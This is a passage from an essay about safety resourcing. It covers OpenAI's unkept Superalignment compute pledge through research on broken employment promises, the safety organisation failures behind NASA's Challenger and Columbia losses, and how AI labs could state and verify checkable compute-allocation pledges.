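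In this example, keeping the promise to Team A always helps more than never having made it. With the large penalty, never making the promise would raise Team A's morale by 9 points, from −7 to 2, while keeping it would raise morale by 27. The difference is 18 points whatever the penalty, because keeping the promise both removes the shortfall and supplies the chips. The missing compute is therefore the team's larger loss even if broken promises hurt a great deal, though executives who regret an extravagant pledge may think their mistake was announcing it.

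There are good reasons to doubt that the result fully applies to a case like OpenAI's. People reading about an imaginary employer haven't turned down another job because of its promises. The field study avoids that problem, but its participants were judging ordinary terms of employment, and probably few of them had an employer that published a specific figure and then reportedly delivered at most a tenth of it.

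A promise also changes what people do before the compute is due. Suppose Team A hires 20 researchers because it expects 20 per cent of the compute, while Team B hires five. If both teams then receive 2 per cent, and that comes to 2,000 chips, Team B has 400 per researcher and Team A has 100. Team A designed its experiments for the larger budget, so they may need far more than that. Its researchers would have more to complain about than Team B's even if they cared only about how much compute they received. OpenAI used its pledge to recruit, so the pledge probably affected who joined the team and who stayed.

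A broken promise suggests that executives' announcements are unreliable, whereas a small budget suggests only that they give safety a low priority. Team A would be foolish to plan around the lab's next statement about safety, though Team B could still believe it. Montes and Zweig measured feelings of violation and behavioural intentions, which might not change much when a person stops believing what the company announces. This loss of credibility is the best reason to think that OpenAI's broken promise did damage beyond that of a small budget.

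### When the employer owes support to a cause

Unlike pay, training and job security, safety compute mostly doesn't benefit the employee, at least if the researchers are right about what it is for. Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of principle*, argued that employers can also offer "ideological currency", meaning credible support for a cause that the employee values. A doctor who believes that the hospital owes its support to public health may perceive a breach if it puts profit first, despite being paid in full and on time.

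A company's mission should matter most to employees who joined because of it. Some programmers accepted lower pay to join OpenAI when it was a non-profit, and the company's commitment to its mission was part of what they got in return. If the company abandoned that commitment, they would lose something their salary didn't make up for. Such a breach can also threaten employees' self-image, because those who see their work as protecting humanity have to wonder why they are there.

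Thompson and Bunderson predicted that employees might try harder when their employer neglects a cause, to make up for what the employer failed to do. An employee whose bonus doesn't arrive may work less in return, but working less for a neglected cause would only harm the cause.

In *Serving the cause when my organization does not*, Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2023) tested this at a large public hospital in China. They surveyed doctors and nurses three times, three to four weeks apart, about whether the hospital had failed to live up to the ideals of medicine, how much they brooded over it, and how much they thought about their own professional values. Supervisors then rated how often each person did things like coming in on a day off for a high-risk patient. The final sample was 362 staff and 129 supervisors.

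The predicted chain of effects appeared, but it was extremely weak. Among staff who identified strongly with their profession, each extra point of perceived breach on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more brooding. Each point of brooding went with 0.09 points more reflection on values, and each point of reflection with 0.13 points more voluntary service to patients. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.005 points of extra service per point of breach. A nurse who moved from seeing no breach to the worst possible rating would therefore score about 0.02 points higher on the five-point service scale. Among staff who identified less with their profession, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

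The raw correlations weaken the case for a special response to ideological breach. Perceived breach of the hospital's ideals correlated with voluntary service at only 0.06, which isn't statistically significant. Complaints about pay and career support correlated with it at 0.01 and 0.04, so ordinary breaches weren't associated with less voluntary service either. Breach of ideals also correlated slightly more strongly with a wish for revenge on the hospital (0.20) than the other two kinds did (0.11 and 0.13). The study is decent evidence that disillusioned medical staff don't neglect their patients, but poor evidence that disillusionment makes them noticeably more dedicated.

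Other tests also gave conflicting results about effort. As Deng and colleagues note, a few earlier studies found that people worked harder after a breach of ideals. Bunderson's *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees* (2001) distinguished doctors' complaints about their employer as a business from complaints that it had failed them as professionals. Business failures were associated mainly with dissatisfaction and leaving, while professional failures were associated with lower commitment and poorer performance, the opposite of what Thompson and Bunderson later suggested. Better evidence supports the more basic claim that employees consider an employer's support for ideals separately from its other inducements. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), a study of Dutch middle managers in education, found that this support helped explain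 how much managers felt they owed their employer, beyond what the other inducements explained.

A safety researcher also has fewer ways to compensate than a nurse. A nurse can stay late with a patient whatever management does, but a researcher who needs 1,000 chips can't make up for them by working longer hours. The researcher may serve the cause best by taking a job at another lab, as Leike did. The hospital study couldn't detect that response, because anyone who left before the third survey dropped out of the sample.

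*Denial and Empathy*, an article about rebuilding trust between employees and employers, also conflicts with the prediction that a cause matters more than personal benefits. It proposes that people react more strongly when misconduct harms them personally than when it harms the organization as a whole. The Superalignment researchers lost support for something they believed in, but they also lost experiments, papers and possibly a reputation. A complaint about compute could come from either loss, so it is hard to say which idea a shortage would test.

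### Reneging and incongruence at OpenAI

OpenAI's pledge was vague enough that it could be understood in very different ways. Members of the Superalignment team may have formed different psychological contracts from the same blog post.

A team that expected 20 per cent in the first year and received 2 per cent had a shortfall of 18 percentage points. Under the smallest version of the pledge, the company owed only 5 per cent that year, so misreading the schedule could account for 15 of those points. The other 3 must have a different explanation, such as a plan to deliver most of the compute later, chips that went to other teams for the same purpose, or reneging. Even a 3-point gap would be enough for a breach if the researchers did their part.

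Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic suggests reneging, but Morrison and Robinson distinguish between being unable to keep a promise and being unwilling to. If the executives learned after July 2023 that they could not spare the chips, they had honestly misjudged their capacity. If they already knew it in July, they let the company publish a promise they did not expect to keep. The word "never" fits both cases, since people often use it with hindsight. It is also hard to call the executives unable when the company had already secured the compute. OpenAI could presumably have delivered more by delaying a model or limiting a product, so "unrealistic" probably meant that the executives considered such sacrifices too great.

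The remark may have had little effect on the team at the time, because Murati made it to Leike and it became public only in 2026. A junior researcher in early 2024 would have known about the refused requests, and perhaps that nobody could explain how to calculate the 20 per cent, but could reasonably have thought that the executives were following an undisclosed schedule. Someone who learned of the remark two years later might feel betrayed, even though it didn't change how much compute the team had received.

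Robinson and Morrison's managers were angrier about a broken promise when it seemed deliberate and when they felt unfairly treated. The company's handling of its pledge had both features. Murati's answer made the failure look deliberate, at least to Leike, and the company kept refusing requests without giving the team a timetable, which many people would consider unfair. Still, nobody has published a survey of how the team felt, and Leike's resignation posts are better evidence of a long disagreement about priorities than of a sense of betrayal.

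Leike was also in an unusual position because he had helped write the promise. His team may have seen him as one of the people who made it, but he depended on executives to honour it. Support from someone employees work with closely can soften the effect of a breach by the company. *Mentors, Supervisors and Role Models*, published in 2009, found that mentoring changed how strongly a breach was related to employees' sense of organizational support six months later. If Leike softened the breach for his team, the researchers lost that protection when he resigned, just as his resignation showed them how bad things were.

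### Repairing trust

An employer that has broken a promise can deny it, explain it, apologize or deliver late. Achnak, Schippers and Vantilborgh (2021), in *To deny, to justify, or to apologize*, compared the first three in a laboratory. They told students they would be paid for solving number puzzles, then announced halfway through that there would be no payment. After one more round of puzzles, each student heard a denial, an apology, an excuse that blamed outside circumstances, an excuse that left the experimenter at fault, or nothing.

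The broken promise briefly raised the students' heart rates, though they didn't report feeling more stressed. None of the responses to the broken promise, including an apology, had a significant effect on how the students recovered. But the experiment had only 105 students, with 16 to 19 in each group, which is enough to detect medium or large effects but not small ones. Losing a few euros promised by a stranger is also very different from losing the resources for a research programme. The experiment gives a company no reason to expect much from an apology, but it can't show that apologies never work.

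Achnak and colleagues had expected an apology or an excuse that blamed outside causes to work best, because both suggest that the failure won't happen again. They expected denial to do badly, since it leaves people unsure what they can count on. By that reasoning, OpenAI chose poorly. Kwon's letter to the senators came close to denying that anything had gone wrong. Murati's reported answer was the least reassuring kind of explanation, because she named a cause inside the company and gave Leike no reason to expect an improvement.

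An apology may reassure staff after an honest mistake but do nothing, or make things worse, after an employer deliberately breaks a promise. *Verbal or Written?* treats a formal apology as a possible precondition for restoring trust and distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. An executive who says "we misjudged how many chips we could spare" admits to an error that better planning could prevent, while one who says "we knew that we couldn't deliver this" confirms that the company's promises are unreliable.

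Compensation seems to help repair trust. Achnak and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust recovered better when organizations combined compensation with a sincere apology. For a safety team, the natural compensation is compute, and if Montes and Zweig are right that people react mainly to what their employer delivers, late compute should do more good than any statement. But there appears to be little direct evidence on late delivery. Some of the damage would also be permanent, because compute that arrives in 2026 is too late for an experiment that might have changed how a company trained its model in 2024.

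QIC-WD advises managers to prevent breaches by avoiding unrealistic promises, especially during recruitment. That would have been good advice for OpenAI. A promise of 5 per cent in the first year, with a published schedule, would have been easier to keep, but it would probably have attracted fewer researchers. A company that recruits with the larger number benefits immediately, and any damage from breaking the promise comes later, possibly when other executives are in charge.

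Compute that arrives late may also go to the wrong people. OpenAI still has until July 2027 to provide the promised compute, and doing so might satisfy its current alignment team. But the team that expected the compute in 2023 no longer exists, and many of its members now work elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore fulfill the commitment in its blog post without giving those researchers what they believed it had promised them.

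## NASA's safety organization before the loss of Columbia

Employees who see a safety team short of money and people often expect an accident. No AI lab has a long enough record to test that expectation, but NASA does. It lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. After each accident, an official inquiry examined who worked on safety at NASA, what resources they had and whom they answered to. Both inquiries found a weak safety organization. The second accident came after a decade of cuts, but it is much harder to establish that the cuts caused it.

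### The silent safety programme

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before its members realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the day before the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made them. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one either.

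NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights. Several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganized, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

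The clearest effect of thin staffing was that nobody did the routine work of putting together the data on O-ring problems across shuttle flights. In the first nine flights, NASA found only one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had some O-ring erosion or leakage in those joints. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the Commission that the pattern "just jumps off the page" once someone puts the data together. The Commission concluded that the accident might have been avoided if the safety programme had worked properly.

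More staff would not have solved every problem, though. Until 1983, Marshall had to report safety problems with its hardware to the shuttle's programme managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. A rule change that year ended most of that reporting. Johnson's own director of safety had submitted the change to streamline the system. The Rogers Commission found it difficult to understand why the change was made.

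The Commission treated the safety staff's lack of independence as a separate failing from understaffing. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware that the safety staff checked. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who had to get each shuttle ready for launch. The Commission recommended a new headquarters office with its own workforce and direct authority over safety throughout NASA.

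NASA created the office without giving it that authority. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each space centre kept its own safety organization, which reported to the centre's director. NASA had fixed the staff shortage for a time but had only partly fixed the reporting lines.

### The cuts of the 1990s

By 1991, some people thought that NASA had overreacted to Challenger and built a safety programme with too many layers of inspection. The agency set out to save 3 to 5 per cent of the shuttle budget every year for five years. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001 under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", wanted to move engineers from the shuttle to the space station and eventually to the exploration of Mars.

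The table gives the Board's figures for the shuttle programme. The second row adjusts the first for inflation, using the price changes implied by the Board's table of NASA's total budget.

| | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 | Change, 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle budget | $4,053m | $2,961m | $3,270m | −19% |
| Shuttle budget at 2002 prices | $4,832m | $3,238m | $3,270m | −32% |
| NASA staff on the shuttle | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 | −55% |
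| Contractors' staff on the shuttle | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 | −40% |

The Board said the programme had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the decade. That is more than the 32 per cent in the table, probably because the Board counted from an earlier year with a higher budget. NASA as a whole lost only 13 per cent. The shuttle lost more because in 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any cost overruns on the space station had to come out of the money for human space flight, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that category. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, told a senator that people had tried to wring money out of the shuttle, as Cowing (2003) reported in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*.

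These figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, including the people who packed its parachutes and trained its crews, so they don't show how many safety staff NASA lost. Some of the fall had little to do with safety checks. For example, a $417 million cut in 1994 came mainly from Congress's decision to cancel a new rocket motor. A review that year by the National Academy of Public Administration found that most of the savings so far had come from greater efficiency.

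The closest figure to a safety budget in the Board's tables is spending on shuttle upgrades, many of which were meant to make the shuttle safer. It fell from $455 million in 1994 to $175 million in 1999, then rose to $380 million in 2002. NASA kept putting upgrades off because it expected to replace the shuttle soon, and an upgrade that needs 20 years to justify its cost looks wasteful on a vehicle with five years left. The planned replacement date kept moving, from 2002 to 2006, then 2012, then 2020 or later.

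### Handing the work to a contractor

In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended that NASA give most shuttle operations to a single company, supervise that company less closely, and reduce its own safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". NASA accepted the advice and in October 1996 signed a contract with United Space Alliance, which took over many inspections that NASA's employees had carried out.

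NASA tried to protect safety through the payment terms of its contract with United Space Alliance. The company had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee. It also kept 35 per cent of whatever it saved, which gave it a reason to look for savings in everything the gates didn't cover.

José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton in August 1995 to object. Kennedy had always used two engineering teams, one from NASA and one from the contractor, to check each other's work. Garcia admitted that this was expensive but considered it the most important reason for the shuttle's success. His argument explains why a workforce can shrink without visible effect. If each team catches 90 per cent of serious errors and they work independently, one error in 100 gets past both, compared with one in ten if there is only one team. With one team, the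 shuttle would still fly safely most of the time, because few errors are fatal on any given flight, and managers could easily conclude that the second team had been unnecessary.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board partly agreed with the critics of the contract. It found no evidence that consolidating the work in one company had by itself made the shuttle technically riskier, but it did find that the transfer of responsibilities had complicated the programme and made communication harder.

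### Warnings before the accident

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress set up after a fatal fire in 1967, criticized the Kraft report within months. In May 1995 it wrote that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The panel also objected that the report had dismissed people with honest reservations as members of a conspiracy to maintain an unneeded "safety shield". The Board described the panel as independent but often not very influential.

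Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle programme at headquarters, argued that moving its management back to Houston would restore the flawed arrangement NASA had used before Challenger. Goldin heard him out several times but went ahead with the move, and O'Connor resigned in 1996. Roy Bridges, the director of Kennedy, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed its staff cuts there, especially those in safety.

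The most detailed warning followed two close calls on a single flight in July 1999. Goldin appointed an independent assessment team led by Harry McDonald, the director of another NASA centre, and it reported in March 2000. The team worried that cuts in money and staff were eroding the procedures that kept the shuttle safe. NASA was "one-deep" in some important technical areas, depending on a single person. The team wanted NASA to hire more employees rather than contractors, and to restore its safety office as an independent overseer instead of a "safety auditor". It also warned against accepting a risk only because nothing had gone wrong so far.

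NASA responded to part of this in early 2000, when it announced that it would stop shrinking and that its human space flight centres would immediately hire several hundred people. But few of them can have gone to the shuttle, because the number of NASA staff working on it rose only from 1,777 in 1999 to 1,786 in 2000, then fell to 1,718 in 2002. NASA also cut its five-year plan for safety upgrades from $1.8 billion in its 2002 budget request to $1.2 billion a year later, because the cost of operating the shuttle had risen and the total budget could not.

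Employees who thought safety was losing out therefore had good evidence, and some of NASA's leaders agreed. Goldin, who had once called such complaints "a bunch of crap", told the White House in June 1999 that the country faced a crisis in space launches and that funding for upgrades was inadequate.

### What the schedule taught the workforce

In 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House put NASA on a kind of probation. The agency had to finish a reduced version of the station on time and within budget, or it would get no money to expand the station. The last major piece of that version, Node 2, was due to launch on a shuttle on 19 February 2004.

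Managers received a screensaver with a clock that counted down to the launch date of Node 2. The heads of the shuttle and station programmes briefed NASA's new administrator, Sean O'Keefe, every month, and on average more than half of their slides dealt with how many spare days remained before the launch. By the autumn of 2002, meeting the date meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months. Managers planned to make employees work through the winter holidays, hired a third shift, and cut or postponed some previously compulsory tests.

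The Board asked people at NASA whether there was undue pressure to meet the date. Several senior managers said there definitely was not, but employees in both programmes said there was, and some worried it might compromise safety. One said people might not be getting enough time to work on problems properly, and another said the pressure probably affected decisions even if nobody wanted it to. The Board concluded that most of the evidence supported the employees.

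This case is the best evidence in the record that staff can judge their leaders' priorities accurately. They judged mostly by what managers measured and asked about, the first of Schein's embedding mechanisms, and only partly by how managers divided the money. O'Keefe and his deputies never had to tell anyone that the schedule mattered more than safety. Managers praised people for every day they saved, and according to the Board, nobody wanted to be the one to say that NASA couldn't meet the date.

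The same employees were much less likely to notice that foam was a threat.

### How foam became acceptable

The shuttle carried its fuel in a large external tank covered in insulating foam. The original specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that might endanger the shuttle, whose heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Debris hit Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Some foam came off on most flights after that. The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a thick wedge of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. The Board found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 per cent.

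The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger launch and used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people in an organization come to accept events that are not supposed to happen. This can happen without anyone deciding to be reckless. Engineers see a small departure from the specification, find a reason to think it is tolerable, and fly again. The safe flight adds to the evidence that the departure is tolerable, so the next one, which may be slightly larger, looks familiar. The Rogers Commission had described a similar progression with the O-rings, where NASA and its contractor first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

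NASA's treatment of foam loss went through the same stages. After the first known loss from the ramp, in 1983, NASA repaired the damaged tiles and closed the case without addressing why the foam had come off. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, and its commander believed that hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be underneath. In 1992 one NASA office classified foam damage as an "accepted flight risk", while another said it was not a safety issue at all. By then managers mostly thought of foam as a maintenance problem, because it meant replacing tiles between flights.

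In October 2002 another piece came off the ramp and dented a booster. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from the ramp as an anomaly, which someone had to resolve before the next launch. This time managers asked for an explanation by a date after the next launch, and they later postponed that date until after the following launch, which was Columbia's.

At the review before the first of those two flights, the safety office at NASA headquarters estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off from the same place. The Board called the calculation a sleight of hand. The office had left out three earlier losses, given the left and right ramps the same odds although only the left had ever lost foam, and assumed that no foam had come off on flights without pictures. It was taking part in the decision and had the relevant reports, yet it still gave managers a reason to fly.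 A larger office might have had time to do better, but this one failed because it lacked scepticism and analytical skill, which more staff would not automatically have provided.

### The requests for pictures of the wing

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam from the ramp hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers found the impact on film the next day, but none of the cameras had a clear view. One lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus because of a poorly maintained lens, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The Board thought that NASA's ability to film launches had declined because of cuts to the budget and the camera team. This is one of the few places in its report where the Board connects a specific cut to something that went wrong during the mission.

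Without good pictures, the engineers who assessed the damage had to rely on a computer model called Crater. NASA had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted holes deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted that result because Crater had exaggerated the damage in tests with small pieces. Boeing had finished moving responsibility for the model from California to Houston that month. The Houston engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced people in California. NASA's situation was close to the "one-deep" problem that the assessment team had described.

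Three people asked for better pictures, which American military telescopes or satellites could probably have taken. Bob Page, who led the group that analysed the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, who was in charge of integrating the shuttle's systems. The same day Rodney Rocha, who co-led the damage assessment team, wrote to ask a manager in his engineering department whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

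Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, which began to look for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team that managed the mission, then asked several senior people whether anyone had a formal "requirement" for pictures. They all said no, but she never asked the engineers who were assessing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers learned that they could get the pictures only if they had a "mandatory need" for them. When the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They would have had to show that the damage was probably serious, but they needed the pictures to find out whether it was. Rocha wrote an angry email in which he called the refusal close to irresponsible and cited the NASA posters telling employees to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it,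 because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

Ham gave several reasons for dropping the request. According to notes the Board obtained, she said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage, although the Board later worked out a rescue that might have saved the crew. The notes also record her saying that the programme didn't want to spend the resources, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out what the pictures would cost. She was concerned, too, that turning the shuttle for the camera would interrupt its experiments. Some managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

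Much of Ham's attention was on the next launch. If foam was dangerous, NASA would have to solve the problem before flying again, and Node 2 would be late. She reread the justification that managers had accepted after the October incident and called it "lousy" in an email, although she had not challenged it at the time. Vaughan's account explains why most people at NASA no longer found foam alarming, but schedule pressure better explains the behavior of a manager who could see that the argument for flying was weak.

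Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, and its crew died.

### Numbers, independence and authority

Nobody had invited the safety staff to take part before Challenger's launch. During Columbia's flight, people did contact them, but they deferred to the managers they were supposed to check. A headquarters safety manager raised the question of pictures with a safety official in Houston, who had heard that the impact was within NASA's normal experience. He also raised it with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, who said he would leave the matter to the shuttle's managers. O'Connor had shown how much he cared about safety by resigning over a safety issue in 1996, before returning in 2002, so the personal commitment of the person in charge of safety was evidently not enough.

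The Board explained that safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and had little capacity to do their own detailed analysis. A safety engineer who disagreed with a shuttle manager had to argue against people who had more information and more analysts, and who controlled the funding for safety work. Even without a threat from the manager, an engineer who expects to need that manager's support next year has a reason to save objections for the clearest cases, and the damage to Columbia's wing was not a clear case without the pictures.

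Under this arrangement, ten more safety engineers could have helped by counting foam losses correctly or checking the use of Crater. But if the shuttle programme had paid for them too, they would have had no more power than their colleagues to insist on the pictures. One official with the authority to order pictures on the safety office's behalf could have obtained them without more staff.

### Whether the cuts caused the accident

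The Board asked whether limits on the shuttle's budget had threatened its safety, and said there was "no straightforward answer". An analysis in 1994 had called the early reductions a healthy tightening. White House officials, members of Congress and, until 1999, NASA's headquarters believed the funding was enough. The Board thought that by 2003 the programme "was operating too close to too many margins". Its statement of the organizational causes, quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, lists years of limited resources alongside the shuttle's original design compromises, changing priorities, schedule pressure and several others.

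Hindsight makes the warnings look more impressive than they were. The Board's staff went through more than 50 earlier reports on NASA, and anyone who reads that many will find some that seem prophetic. The warnings quoted above were about staffing, complacency and independence, and none predicted that foam would break a wing. Even before most of the cuts, experts had predicted a second accident. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated in 1989 that if each flight had a 98 per cent chance of success, NASA had an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights.

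A similar calculation indicates that a single accident is weak evidence that the cuts raised the risk. Over the 88 shuttle flights after Challenger, including Columbia's last, the chance of at least one loss was 59 per cent if the risk was 1 per cent per flight, and 83 per cent if the cuts had doubled it to 2 per cent on every flight. An accident was likely in both cases, so the loss of Columbia raises the odds of the doubled risk, relative to the lower one, by a factor of only about 1.4.

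The timing also weakens the case made by critics of the cuts. In 2002 the shuttle program's budget, adjusted for inflation, was slightly higher than in any year since 1996, and the shuttle had flown safely in the years between, when it had less money. NASA had begun to accept foam losses by 1992, before the steepest cuts. If budgets were the main cause, the worst decisions about foam should have come later and the accident somewhat earlier.

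Vaughan's work gives a good reason to treat a run of safe years with a small budget as weak evidence that the budget is adequate. When a safety organization weakens, fewer people question small departures from the rules, and these accumulate until one of them coincides with bad luck, so accidents don't begin at once. If foam of the same size had hit a less vulnerable part of the shuttle in 2003, NASA would have counted the flight as another success. An experienced workforce can also carry on for years after a cut, until its members retire and nobody replaces them. NASA had a hiring freeze for most of the 1990s.

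But this reply makes the claim about resources harder to test. If a cut can contribute to an accident ten years later, almost any accident will have a cut somewhere in its past. The details of the mission are more convincing than the totals. Neglected cameras and an inexperienced analyst made it harder to assess the damage, and both were related to how NASA and its contractors had allocated money and people. Neither would have mattered much if Ham had let the Defense Department photograph the shuttle.

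A NASA employee in 2002 would have been right to conclude from the staffing figures and the countdown clock that safety was losing priority to the schedule, but wrong to conclude that managers didn't care whether astronauts died. Several managers later said that accepting the case for flying after the October incident had been a serious mistake, which suggests that they believed the case when they accepted it.

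### What NASA changed

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters. The authority would decide on any exceptions to technical requirements and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The Board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have direct authority over the shuttle's whole safety organization, with its own resources. This was close to what the Rogers Commission had asked for 17 years earlier. Finally, the Board recommended that NASA fly only as often as its resources allowed.

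NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists could investigate problems without relying on the programme concerned. The Center was already on the agenda at the September 2003 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003). The agency also redesigned the bipod ramp and arranged for the shuttle to be photographed routinely in orbit, so engineers no longer had to prove a mandatory need for pictures. Crews began to inspect the wings with a camera on a long boom.

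Later reviews were mixed. An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, reported in August 2005 that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations the Board wanted carried out before the next launch. All three were technical, and one was to stop the tank from shedding debris. Seven panel members added a much harsher assessment of NASA's leadership and culture. On the first flight after the accident, that July, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank and missed the shuttle. NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year, whereas it had kept flying after foam came off in 2002.

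The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, and NASA retired it in 2011. That record is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Even with no improvement, a shuttle with a 1 per cent risk on each flight would have had an 80 per cent chance of completing 22 flights safely.

### The comparison with AI labs

David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team in 2026, has argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, where a rare failure could also be catastrophic. NASA's experience supports him on at least one point: safety staff need people, money and authority that the managers they check can't take away. The executives who refused the Superalignment team's requests for flex compute were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research. A team without chips may be unable to run the experiments that would prove it needs them, much as Rocha's team needed pictures to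 justify asking for them. The comparison is weaker in other respects. NASA had film of most launches and a written rule about debris, so anyone with the time could have counted how often foam broke the rule, but nobody has a comparable specification for a safe superintelligence. The shuttle's staff also shrank by two-fifths while the vehicle stayed much the same, whereas nearly everything at the leading labs is growing. A safety team there could get more people and chips every year and still fall further behind the models it has to test.

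## Can a lab's allocation be measured and disclosed?

The board that investigated the Columbia accident could compare the shuttle's budgets and staff numbers year by year because NASA is a public agency and had kept the figures. Nobody outside a leading AI lab, and few people inside one, could do the same for its safety research. The best available number, Anthropic's 6 per cent, covers only one week.

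Counting chip-hours is easier than agreeing on which ones qualify as safety research, or stopping a company from changing the criteria once someone starts checking.

### The terms of a checkable promise

To avoid the vagueness of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, a company would have to specify at least seven terms before making its own. The table gives a hypothetical pledge and shows what the company could do if it left each term unspecified.

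| Term | Example | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 per cent of the compute used for research and development | Choose whichever total gives the best percentage |
| Date of the total | Measured afresh each quarter | Promise a share of today's chips, which soon becomes a tiny share of the whole |
| Period | Every quarter from 2027 to 2029 | Leave nearly all of it to the final months |
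| Kind of chips | Hours weighted by each chip's power | Hand over old chips that no other team wants |
| Safety work | Projects whose main aim is safety, excluding filters on customers' requests | Count almost anything that makes a product more reliable |
| Who classifies | An outside auditor, to whom staff can appeal | Let the executives who divide the chips grade their own decisions |
| Shortfall | The company adds the missing percentage to the next quarter's share and tells staff why | Miss the target and say nothing |

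The averaging period needs particular care. If the company promised its safety researchers an average of 8 per cent of its research compute over a year, it could give them nothing until December and then 96 per cent for that month, which is far more than they could use.

A company can also make up too little of a shortfall if it measures the shortfall in chip-hours. Suppose it falls 2 percentage points short this year and its compute triples by next year. Making up the same number of chip-hours would take only two-thirds of a percentage point of next year's compute. The example in the table avoids this because the company makes up the shortfall as a percentage.

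The company would also have to decide whether to count the compute it offers or the compute that researchers use. If it counts only use, it could miss its target because the safety team was slow to hire. If it counts offers, executives could offer 1,000 chips on a Friday for that weekend, leaving the team little time to plan how to use them. A reasonable compromise would be to count chips that the team could have reserved a month ahead.

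A company could publish all of this without revealing how many chips it has, since a percentage doesn't disclose the total.

### From chip logs to published shares

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a method for producing such percentages. Their main aim is to let companies prove that they are slowing capabilities research. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI by about a year. The same records would show how much compute other research receives.

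A company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, it would record the owner, the time, the type of chip, the GPU-hours, and the code and data used. If an AI agent started the job, the company would also record which agent it was and any further jobs that the job started, so that an auditor could trace a large batch of automated experiments back to its origin. For customers' requests, the company would log the account, the model and the number of tokens, and keep the conversation unless the customer's contract forbids it.

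Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. The conversion ratio can considerably change the safety team's measured share. Suppose a lab has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones, and its safety researchers have 200 of the old ones. They have 6.7 per cent of the computing power if a new chip counts as two old ones, but 4 per cent if it counts as four. Either ratio might be fair, depending on the job, so Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

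AI software and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but don't think the exact line matters much, provided that a company can't make large capabilities gains with compute classified as something else. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, for example because new racks are not yet running.

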